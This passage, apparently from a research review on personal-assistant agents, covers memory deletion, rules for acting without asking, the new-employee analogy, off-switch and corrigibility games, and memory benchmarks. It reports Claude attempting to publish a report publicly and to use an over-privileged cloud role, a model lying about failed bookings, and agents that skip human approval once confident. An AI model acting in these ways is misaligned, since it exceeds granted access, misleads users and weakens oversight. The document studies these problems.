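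Deleting a note may also leave behind things the agent has already made from it. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion has to remain effective even after a system has turned a memory into a reusable skill or trained it into the model. Removing a preference from a model's weights is much harder than deleting a line of text, which is a strong reason to keep personal preferences in separate notes. Even then, a rule made from a note can remain after the note is gone. For example, the user might delete "no calls before ten" while the calendar tool continues to hold every early call for approval. To prevent this, the agent needs to record which rules it made from each note and delete them with the note.

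## Letting the agent decide more without asking, and the comparison with a new employee

Even an assistant with correct, current notes can waste its user's time by asking about every booking. It has little reason to ask about the next seat if the user has agreed with its last thirty seat choices, but it should still ask before choosing its first present for the user's mother.

### When an agent can act alone

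An agent can make a decision without asking if

*pL* < *C*,

where *p* is the chance that its choice is wrong, *L* is what the user loses if it is, and *C* is the asking cost. This is the value-of-information rule for a user who always answers correctly, since asking then saves *pL* on average.

The agent can estimate *p* by counting. If the user has agreed with all *k* of its earlier decisions of the same type, the chance that the next one is right is roughly

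(*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2).

This formula, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the first decision. It gives 50% with no record and 90% after eight decisions. The chance of an error is 1/(*k* + 2), so the agent can act alone once *k* + 2 is greater than *L*/*C*. With the asking cost of 0.15 from earlier examples, the requirements are:

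| Possible mistake | Loss | Agreed decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong seat | 0.4 | 1 |
| A hotel far from the meetings | 1 | 5 |
| A non-refundable hotel over budget | 5 | 32 |
| An email that offends a major client | 20 | 132 |

After five agreed hotel bookings, the chance of a mistake is one in seven, so the expected loss is 0.143, just below the loss from asking. The email needs 132 agreed decisions because a mistake in it causes twenty times the loss. A user who sends two such emails a month would have to check them for five and a half years.

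When the stakes are high, it is usually easier to make a mistake less harmful than to prove that one is unlikely. Suppose the assistant holds each client email for an hour and the user reliably checks the queue. If this reduces the loss from 20 to 1, five agreed decisions are enough. Refundable fares and spending limits also reduce the loss from a mistake.

A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but offending a client would harm the user just as much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow automatically with capability. Much of that decision rests on *L* and *C*, because they depend on what the user would lose and how much they mind being asked.

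### What to count

The formula's usefulness depends on how decisions are grouped into types. If the assistant treats all hotels as one type, five agreed bookings for work trips would allow it to choose the user's honeymoon hotel without asking. If it treats "winter work trips to Boston" as a separate type, it may never collect five agreed bookings. A reasonable compromise is to separate decisions when there is a clear reason for the preference or the loss to differ, such as who is paying, who else is affected, or whether the user can cancel.

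Starting from 50% is also arbitrary. It is too low for preferences most people share, such as avoiding a six-hour layover, and too high for picking one hotel out of a hundred. An agent that knows what other users chose could start from a better estimate.

The count also provides little evidence if the user approves everything without reading it. The assistant can get better evidence by recording its prediction before it asks an open question. If it writes down "the hotel near the office", asks "Which of these would you like?" and gets that answer, the user has confirmed the prediction without seeing it. This takes no extra time for the user if the assistant was going to ask the question anyway.

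### Taking autonomy back

An agent that stops asking also stops collecting this evidence, because silence doesn't count as agreement. It should therefore still ask occasionally, perhaps for one booking in twenty, and tell the user what it decided for the others.

If the user has rejected *m* of the agent's *n* decisions, the estimated chance of an error becomes (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose the assistant chooses six hotels correctly and then gets the seventh wrong. The estimated chance that the next one is wrong rises to 2/9, or 22%, and the assistant has to ask again. The user has to agree with its next five choices before it can go back to booking without asking. For the client emails, one mistake raises the number of decisions required from 132 to 265.

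These figures assume that the user's preferences have not changed. If the mistake happened because the user changed employer, the old bookings are weak evidence of the new budget, and the assistant should restart its count for every decision that depended on the old job, but it has no reason to start asking about seats again. If the mistake was more expensive than the assistant had assumed, it should also raise *L*, which may mean it has to keep asking about that decision even with a good record. The user should also be able to end the arrangement at any time by saying "ask me about hotels again".

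The agent also has to notice a problem soon enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that asking for help is most valuable before an agent commits to an action. If an assistant first doubts the date after paying for a non-refundable ticket, it is too late to ask, even if the doubt is justified.

Claude Code has a simple mechanism for withdrawing autonomy. In its auto mode, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. The check targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic, auto mode also ignores standing permissions broad enough to let any code run, but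 keeps narrower ones. These limits depend on the stakes of an action and are the same for every user, so the mechanism works without the agent learning anything about the user.

### How users give Claude Code more autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

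Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced people interrupted about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that newcomers check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible change in how people supervise, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

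Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

The study doesn't show that users gave the agent more autonomy because it had learned their preferences. Some may have changed a default they disliked. People who found the agent unreliable probably gave up long before 750 sessions, which would leave a more trusting group. The models and the product also improved over the same period.

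Users also get better at giving instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to rate how well the user understood the task in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A novice's message typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to twelve actions and 3,200 words. An agent may therefore work longer without interruption because its user has become more skilled, even if it has learned nothing about them.

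Standing permissions are no better as evidence of learning. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing it to run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any shell command and another 43% allow a program such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive. The agent learns from such a rule that the user doesn't want to be asked about Python, but not what they want a Python program to do.

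These users do seem to separate types of decision. In the expertise study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. This roughly fits the rule if a wrong plan wastes more work than a badly chosen command, and if the user's preferences are mostly about the result. Serious decisions may also be rare enough to ask about. On Anthropic's public service for developers, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, so asking before each one would interrupt few people. But nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where work is often easy to undo. An assistant that buys tickets and sends emails would have to ask more often.

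### Who compares an agent to a new employee

Companies that sell agents often present them as new colleagues. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform for businesses that gives agents "shared context, onboarding, hands-on learning with feedback, and clear permissions and boundaries". In Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026), an OpenAI executive calls them "teammates". In an October 2025 interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern", but added that agents could not yet do such a person's work. A year later, they do a good deal of that work in software.

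*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes the comparison more carefully, starting from the fact that no employment contract covers everything. The two sides can't foresee every situation, it takes effort to write down even the ones they can foresee, and some conditions are too hard to describe or verify. A user's instructions to an agent have gaps for much the same reasons. People also leave some matters open on purpose, to settle when they come up, because they expect to know more by then. A user with no hotel budget in mind can do this too, which is another reason for an agent not to ask everything at the start.

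Several habits of good managers also apply to agents. A new employee asks a lot of questions in the first weeks, when the answers will be useful for longest. Many employers set a trial period. A manager may let someone order stationery on the first day but not sign contracts until the second year, so trust grows separately for each type of task, as in the table above.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a model from the economics of employment that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get the decision one wants in practice. A user who has to approve every hotel has formal authority. But if the assistant shows only one hotel and the user knows nothing about the others, the assistant has in effect made the choice. An approval step therefore needs to give the user enough information to disagree.

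If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time preparing pupils for tests and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, if a developer rewards an agent for asking fewer questions, the agent could learn to guess more often and serve the user worse, because questions are easier to count than a guest's mild disappointment with a hotel.

A manager might also trust an employee who often asks for advice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider treating an AI system's willingness to ask as a sign that its goals match its user's, but they warn against relying only on the number of questions. A system could ask about matters where it already agrees with the user and act alone where it disagrees. They have advanced, scheming systems in mind, but a careless assistant could do the same by accident if it checked every seat choice with the user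 and never mentioned how it chose hotels.

### Where an agent differs from an employee

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the comparison mainly to show what an agent lacks. Suppose a worker's contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom add an unwritten term against breaking things, and a worker who ignored it could expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes lacks that unwritten term, so it knocks the vase over.

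A rule such as "never break anything" would not fix this. The boxes might contain medical supplies for dying people, in which case breaking the vase would not matter, but the vase might also be sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an agent must be able to consult a society's norms, as a worker does, because its designers cannot list them all in advance.

Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that language models, unlike this robot, have read an enormous amount about vases, manners and law, and would usually walk around the vase without instructions. That knowledge explains why a modern assistant can start work with so few questions. But a model can know a norm and still break it while pursuing a task. Anthropic describes three incidents in its own offices that auto mode prevented. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish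 it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Most new employees would have known not to do either. The company chose these examples to promote a safety feature, so they show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. General knowledge also doesn't include the customs of one office or family. An employee picks these up from lunches and overheard conversations, but an agent usually has to be given them in writing.

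An employee also improves through practice. Patel (2025), a podcaster who writes about AI, argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and find small improvements as they work. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel complains that users of language models can rewrite the instructions but can't produce anything like this kind of learning.

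For the preferences of one user, the complaint is only partly right. A note can record a preference like "no calls before ten", and the agents with memory described earlier made fewer mistakes from one session to the next. Patel's argument is stronger for tacit preferences. An assistant who has worked for someone for years can often tell which invitations that person would enjoy, even though neither of them could write this down as a rule. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sceptical than Patel about several of these points. Developers could in principle train a model on one person's corrections, but that would make it much harder to inspect or delete what the agent had learned.

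An employer who gives an employee more freedom can also rely partly on the employee's fear of the consequences, which a user can't do with an agent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that an employer can dismiss someone who refuses to accept criticism, and that this protection fails if the employee is crafty enough to avoid dismissal. An agent doesn't pay for a hotel it books by mistake, and threatening to replace it has no effect unless its training gives it some reason to care. The user bears the loss, unless the law or the contract makes the company that sold the agent responsible.

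Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept in principle, but not in practice, the usual answer that an agent doesn't need such threats because it has no wishes of its own. An agent pursues the goal its training actually gave it, and that goal conflicts with the user's wherever the two differ, even if nobody intended it. The model that learned to lie about failed bookings to get a thumbs-up is an example. Until developers can rule out such differences, good behaviour in small matters is weaker evidence about an agent than about a person with a reputation to protect.

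Finally, many agents are copies of the same model, so a flaw in the model can affect all its users on the same day, whereas an employee who misunderstands an instruction harms one employer. A single agent can also make forty bookings before a person notices that the first was wrong, so it may need a limit on how many decisions it makes between reports.

Unlike an employee, an assistant can also start running on a different model overnight. A user who has checked 132 emails has evidence about the model that wrote them, but its replacement may interpret the same notes differently. The notes are still useful, but the assistant should treat the change as a reason to repeat part of the trial, at least for serious decisions.

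Copies have one clear advantage: they can share experience. A new assistant can start with a good idea of what thousands of other travellers preferred, while a new employee has only their own past. The comparison with a new employee is a good guide to how a user should begin with an agent, but a poor guide to how far the user can eventually trust it, because so much of what makes an experienced employee safe comes from outside the contract.

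### The off-switch game

The counting rule lets an agent stop asking when the question would take more effort than it saves. More worryingly, an agent can also stop because it has become so sure of what the user wants that it sees no point in letting them object. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a small game between a robot and a human.

The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human, and it has only a belief about *U*. It has three choices. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and its incentive to wait is

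Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off.

Suppose the assistant plans a purchase that is worth 1 to the user if it is right and −4 if it is wrong. These are the expected values of acting and waiting, leaving out the effort of answering:

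| How sure the assistant is | Acts at once | Waits for a user who never errs | Waits for a user who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If the user never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good as acting, because the user stops the purchase only when it would do harm. But the advantage shrinks from 0.40 to 0.04 to nothing as the assistant becomes surer. If the user misjudges one purchase in twenty, the assistant does better by going ahead once it is more than about 98.7% sure. It goes ahead because it calculates that the user is more likely to block a good purchase than to catch a bad one, not because anyone programmed it to resist.

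Sometimes that conclusion is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an assistant that is 99.9% sure when it shouldn't be will make the same calculation and ignore a user who is right. Agents that stopped asking because of outdated notes had a mild form of this problem, though they still accepted corrections.

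An agent that doubts everything is useless. In the game, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra doubt reduces that value more sharply when the robot has more actions to choose from. The counting formula helps a little because it never reaches 100%, so the agent always keeps some doubt about whether the next decision will resemble the earlier ones. But the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the agent has been counting the wrong thing.

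### A trial period, and how an agent can pass it wrongly

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask how often a robot should follow orders while it learns what a person wants. They prove that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of the person does better on average by acting on its best estimate of their preferences than by always obeying. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

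The result reverses when the robot's model leaves something out. In simulations with ten features that could matter to a person, robots whose models lacked some of those features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that followed every order. An assistant should therefore lean towards considering too many possible reasons for a choice rather than too few.

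Milli and colleagues also propose what amounts to a trial period. The robot obeys its first orders (ten in the simulations), even when its own estimate of the person's preferences favors a different action. For each order separately, it finds the preferences that would best explain the order and checks whether those preferences would have led it to the same action. If they often would not, its model of the person's preferences is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features and did no harm to the others.

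For example, the user might choose a hotel that is more expensive, farther away and worse reviewed than another on the list. If the assistant considers only price, distance and reviews, no combination of preferences explains this choice. The assistant has learned that something else matters, perhaps a friend who lives nearby, and that it isn't ready to choose hotels alone.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an agent can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a person always picks the better of two actions, but the agent's model treats them as a single action. The model fits every order perfectly, so the agent finishes its trial and then takes the worse action every time. A travel assistant could do this if its notes had only "aisle" and "window" and the user always took an aisle seat with extra legroom. It would score 100% during the trial and then book ordinary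 aisle seats. Counting agreed decisions has the same weakness, because the count can only be as precise as the assistant's description of the choice.

Carey objects more broadly that uncertainty makes an agent accept correction only if the uncertainty covers whatever is wrong. In one of his games, the agent has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its account of what the person values. In half of those cases, it takes an action worth −50 to the person, which it believes is excellent. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is larger than the best possible result of 2. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it. If the designers build in obedience to the button separately, the person can get 0.9 on average, but only if the agent cannot avoid the button.

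An essay on the dispute, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), illustrates this with an AI that will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. Similarly, an assistant could ask about seats and hotels for a trip the user no longer intends to take.

### Replies to the critics

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised some of these limits in the original work. Their game has one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. They note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds further exceptions by giving the robot information that the human lacks. An assistant that has read fifty hotel reviews is in this position with a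 user who has read none. In this game, even if the human is perfectly rational, the two sometimes do best when the robot avoids being switched off, and letting them exchange a limited number of messages can make the robot defer less.

Defenders can answer that these results concern what is best for the human, so an agent that defers less may be serving the human better. That is true within the games, where the robot shares the human's goal from the start. But uncertainty about a user's wishes gives an agent a reason to defer only if it cares about those wishes, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting an agent to pursue a human's goal at all is an unsolved problem.

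Other proposals rely less on the agent's uncertainty to make it defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and its incentive to accept oversight comes from the rewards it learns rather than from built-in uncertainty about the human's goals. This suits an assistant that makes many small decisions, but a mistake in the rewards could teach it to ask at the wrong times. Carey prefers a simple module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Its code should be short enough to verify, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks this design is feasible within an assistance game, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone, not to assistance games themselves.

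*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues instead that an agent that cares about people's preferences will probably also care about whether it disobeys a clear request. In the off-switch game, an objection matters only as evidence about whether the action is good. But people also care about being obeyed. A user who wants to see every client email before it goes out has an interaction preference, and the assistant violates it by sending one unseen, even if the wording is exactly what the user would have chosen. If the assistant counts that violation as a loss in its own right, being certain about the email no longer gives it a reason to skip the approval. It could still misread the request or fail to follow it, so the mail program should hold emails that could do serious harm until the user approves them.

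## Measuring whether the agent needs less help from task to task

If an assistant asks twenty questions in its first week and four in its tenth, it may have learned what its user wants, it may have started to guess, or the later tasks may have been easier. The user may also make fewer corrections, either because the assistant makes fewer mistakes or because the user is tired of pointing them out.

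Easier tasks can greatly reduce the number of messages an agent needs. In one part of the 19-person study by Mehri and colleagues, which covered writing, mathematics and coding, an agent without a memory needed 8.7 messages per conversation in the first session and 5.7 in the second. The agent could not have learned anything about the participants, so the second problem was probably easier, or the participants had become quicker at the exercise.

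To separate these explanations, researchers need several measures:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Task success | The share of tasks where the agent's first result fits what the user wants, before any correction |
| Questions and corrections | The number of each per task, counted separately |
| User effort | The asking cost of every question, plus the effort of making corrections |
| Net benefit | The value of the results minus the user's effort |
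| Success on new task types | Task success on kinds of work the agent has not yet done for this user |
| Success after a change | Task success on decisions that depend on a preference the user has changed |

An agent that guesses asks fewer questions but usually succeeds less often. Wang and colleagues compared policies for asking by their net benefit, which shows whether the saved effort was worth the extra mistakes. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone, measures whether the agent completed an action separately from whether it did so in the way the user wants. It also measures whether the agent involved the user only when necessary. When encouraged to clarify, the agents asked more questions, including unnecessary ones.

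### A test over twenty tasks

Suppose researchers test the assistant that books travel and arranges meetings by running three versions of it on the same twenty tasks in the same order. One has no memory, one keeps notes, and one receives the user's true preferences before each task. If the version without memory asks fewer questions over time, the tasks are getting easier. If the version with the true preferences fails, the cause is something other than not knowing what the user prefers.

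The first five tasks introduce flights, hotels and meetings. After that, every group of five has three familiar tasks and two new ones. Some new tasks depend on a preference the assistant may already know, such as the user's seat preference for a train, and others require new information, such as the user's taste in restaurants. An assistant that is learning should start asking questions again when it reaches a restaurant task.

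After task 10, a new employer cuts the user's hotel limit from $250 to $180. The user mentions this only if the assistant asks about the limit or books a hotel over the new limit. At least two hotel bookings should follow, to show whether the assistant detects the change and, if not, whether one correction is enough. The four-phase test by Liang and colleagues also measured success after a change, but it changed many preferences at once.

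These invented figures are averages over many users, for one assistant that learns and another that gradually starts to guess:

| Tasks | Questions per task (both assistants) | Right first time: learning | Right first time: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 6–10 | 1.0 | 90% | 70% |
| 11–15 | 0.6 | 80% | 60% |
| 16–20 | 0.4 | 90% | 60% |

The two assistants differ in how well they complete the tasks, even though their question counts look equally good. One gets worse as it asks fewer questions, while the other does worse when the hotel limit changes and then recovers.

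Suppose the assistant without a memory asks two questions on every task and is right 90% of the time. As in the earlier seat example, a right result is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0.6, and each question or correction subtracts 0.15 for the user's effort. If the user corrects every mistake once, the net benefit over twenty tasks is 15.6 for the learning assistant, 13.7 for the guessing one and 12.9 for the one without a memory. Guessing beats asking the same questions every time because these mistakes do little harm. If a wrong result is worth −1 instead, the figures become 11.6, 4.1 and 9.7, and guessing is the worst. Researchers who report net benefit should therefore calculate it under more than one assumption about how much a mistake matters.

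The test is harder to run with real people. Researchers can check a booking against a simulated user's profile, but a real person may accept a wrong booking without objecting. Researchers could show people the full list of hotels after the task, outside the conversation, and ask which one they would have chosen. They cannot write down a person's tacit preferences for the third version to use. One person also cannot do the same twenty tasks three times without being influenced by the earlier rounds, so each version needs its own group of people. The groups have to be large because, with a single user, each row of the table would cover five tasks, and one mistake would change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

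### Twenty sessions with the same user

Mehri and colleagues' benchmark, *MultiSessionCollab*, comes close to this design, though its users' preferences never change. Its simulated users bring 20 problems from each of five collections, which cover mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. Only the user can see the problem. The user keeps a draft answer and updates it only when the agent's reply is helpful and follows their preferences.

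Mehri and colleagues measure success by whether the final draft is right, effort by the number of objections, and length by the number of messages. These are the averages for the largest model they tested, Llama-3.3-70B:

| Condition | Problems solved | Objections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users without preferences | 62.3% | – | 12.4 |
| Users with preferences, agent without memory | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
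| Agent with memory | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |
| Agent given the true preferences | 46.3% | 1.61 | 14.2 |

The memory removed about three-quarters of the objections that knowing the user's preferences could remove. The agent with memory also succeeded as often as one given the true preferences, apparently because its notes included when each preference applied and how to satisfy it. But users still objected 1.6 times per session to the agent that was given their preferences, so most of the objections that remained with memory were probably failures to follow a preference, which better learning would not fix.

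The gain in success comes partly from the design, since the simulated user ignores a correct explanation in the wrong style, while a real person would often use it anyway. The effort measure also doesn't count questions, so an agent that asked ten questions and never violated a preference would get a perfect effort score, and only the message count would show the burden on the user.

Memory did not help every model, and the quality of the notes mattered. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B's success rate fell from 36.2% to 35.2% with memory, then rose to 39.6% after the researchers trained it to write notes that covered users' objections more completely.

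The study with people gave similar results over three sessions. By the third coding session, conversations took 6.3 messages with memory and 10.1 without, and participants rated their satisfaction at 3.9 and 2.6 out of 5, respectively. When the work was mixed, the corresponding figures were 4.7 and 7.1 messages, with satisfaction at 4.3 and 2.5. Satisfaction was about the same in the first session, when neither agent knew anything about the participants. However, the participants were volunteers with backgrounds in computing and electrical engineering, and the researchers assigned the preferences and told participants to enforce them. The study is good evidence that memory helps people who state what they want, but it doesn't show whether memory helps the many users who don't.

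### Scoring the first attempt

The planning benchmark by Tang and colleagues, Ask2Decide, gives an exact way to measure whether an agent asked about the right things. It scores every plan from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. A solver then computes how much a missing fact could matter:

Δ = min over *x* of max{ℓ(*x*; without the fact), ℓ(*x*; with the fact)}.

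Here ℓ is the loss of plan *x*. The solver takes the worse of each plan's two losses, then finds the plan with the smallest result. If Δ is zero, one plan is best whether or not the fact holds. Unlike the value of information, this measure needs no probabilities, so it gives an unlikely fact as much weight as a likely one.

These are the results for four models on the 43 tasks, with a simulated user:

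| Model | Questions per task | Loss, first plan | Loss, last plan | Loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, so it was the least demanding by question count, but nearly all its first plans were impossible to carry out. It could plan well when it had the facts, so its failures came mainly from not asking.

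The user could reject a plan, and the agent could then revise it up to twice. Three of the models ended with almost the same loss, although the losses on their first plans had differed much more. A rejection shows an agent that something is wrong and often indicates what, so an agent that asked poor questions can still end with a good result. Task success in the twenty-task test should therefore count only the first result.

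Asking more questions did not reliably help. On the 17 tasks in the main group of large problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered, compared with 39% of similar facts that did not matter.

Each of these tasks is a single session, and the missing information is mostly factual, such as when a van has to be back, so the benchmark doesn't measure learning across tasks. The twenty-task test could still use the benchmark's controls by pairing a preference that affects a booking with one that sounds equally relevant but doesn't affect it, such as a meal preference on a flight that serves no food.

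### Whether memory repays its cost

A memory system uses computing time to write, organise and search its notes. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of these systems with keeping the raw conversations and searching them in two rounds when needed, using three benchmarks and three models. Searching the raw conversations was more accurate in 90 of the 99 comparisons, and many of the memory systems cost substantially more to run.

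Any memory was still much better than none. On PersonaMem-v2, the user-preference test that Lu and colleagues used to evaluate HabitusMem, GPT-5.6 Luna got 28.5% right with no history, 38–46% with the memory systems, 48.4% with the plain search, and 69.7% when the researchers supplied the relevant passages.

He et al. traced the losses to two main causes. Some systems dropped information when they wrote their notes, and one kept only about 80% of a sample of facts intact. Facts also became harder to find when a system reworded them or split them among several entries. Searching the original conversations alongside the notes helped with both problems. With another model, it raised one system's accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 from 48.2% to 53.0%, above the 48.7% for plain search.

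These results seem to conflict with MemPABench, where search barely helped agents choose how to help and a text file did better. Mehri and colleagues also found that giving Llama-3.3-70B the full history lowered its success on medical problems from 45.8% to 44.1%, while short notes raised it to 50.0%. The results probably differ because the three benchmarks in *Memory Tax* include many questions about past conversations, and these questions resemble the passages that answer them more closely than a new task resembles an old complaint.

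The twenty-task test should therefore include a fourth assistant that only searches the old conversations. If the assistant with notes does no better than this one, its memory isn't worth the extra computing. However, He et al. did not measure the user's effort, and a memory that needs more computing could still be worthwhile if it saves the user a few questions.

### Remembering how to work with someone

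In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied where memory fails. They generated 3,065 long histories of a user and an agent, each with about 17 sessions, and human annotators checked what the agent should have remembered. Some of these memories describe the user, while others cover how this agent should work with this user, such as a procedure they have agreed on or a decision the agent should leave alone.

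Twenty models then answered questions about the histories. Given the right memories, they were correct 79–96% of the time. When they had to build and search their own memory, accuracy averaged 48% for the 16 open-weight models and 57% for the four proprietary ones. The best, Kimi K3, reached 75%.

On average, the models saved only 15–18% of what the annotators considered worth keeping, and about four in five of their deletions were mistakes. An agent that deletes a valid preference will have to ask the user about it again, which may increase the number of questions it asks.

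The open-weight models correctly answered 55% of questions about the working relationship and 40% of those about the user. This is more encouraging than the MemPABench results, but the models only had to answer questions, not act on what they remembered.

Tao and colleagues also found a way to detect guessing. With each model using its own memory, the small Qwen3-4B got 43.6% of answers right and the larger Qwen3.5-9B got 38.1%, although the larger model was better at every separate step. The small model scored higher because it was more likely to attempt an answer. The memories it had retrieved did not support 27% of its correct answers, compared with 10% for the larger model. When only supported answers were counted, the larger model led by 34.2% to 31.7%. The twenty-task test could use the same check and treat a correct seat booking as a guess if the assistant's notes contain nothing about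 seats.

### How simulated users differ from people

Most of these results come from simulated users that answer at once, never contradict themselves and tell the truth. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, a role normally given to a language model, and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score than people did.

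The simulators made the conversations easier. They tended to supply the details all at once, while people gave them in pieces. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. More capable models were not consistently more realistic. The automatic scoring was also unreliable. People judged 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

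Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user averaged 50%. The average with people in the United States was close, at 45%, but the results differed more at particular levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 31% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39%. Chance may explain part of the rise from 0% to 31%, because the researchers picked tasks that the agent had failed in all five trial runs, but it less easily explains the drop from 60% to 39%.

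The agent in that study, GPT-4o, is old, but the differences among its users still matter. It succeeded on 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user predicted results less well for the second group. Seshadri and colleagues also found that switching the model behind the simulated user changed the success rate by up to nine percentage points. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), switching that model made little difference, with a standard deviation of about two points. That is reassuring about the choice of simulator, but simulators that produce similar results may still all differ from people.

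A simulator may be unrealistic because it follows its instructions so well. In *iPrefBench*, 96.6% of the simulated user's replies to four agents matched its profile or the hidden details of the task and answered exactly what the agent had asked. Real people often add something useful or miss the point of a question, and some give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the standard simulator for the airline and retail tasks ends a conversation only when it has met its goal. A real user who abandons the assistant after its third question would make the average number of questions look lower.

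Conclusions about learning from corrections are the most at risk of not holding for real users. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 43% of people's replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Real users would therefore probably teach an agent more slowly than the simulated ones in *MultiSessionCollab* and the test by Liang and colleagues. The finding that agents learned more from corrections than from questions could also weaken or reverse, because users have to volunteer the missing information in a correction, whereas a question prompts them for it.

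Estimates of net benefit are also uncertain, because simulated users don't get bored. Researchers have to decide how much effort each question takes, and the tenth question may annoy a person far more than the first.

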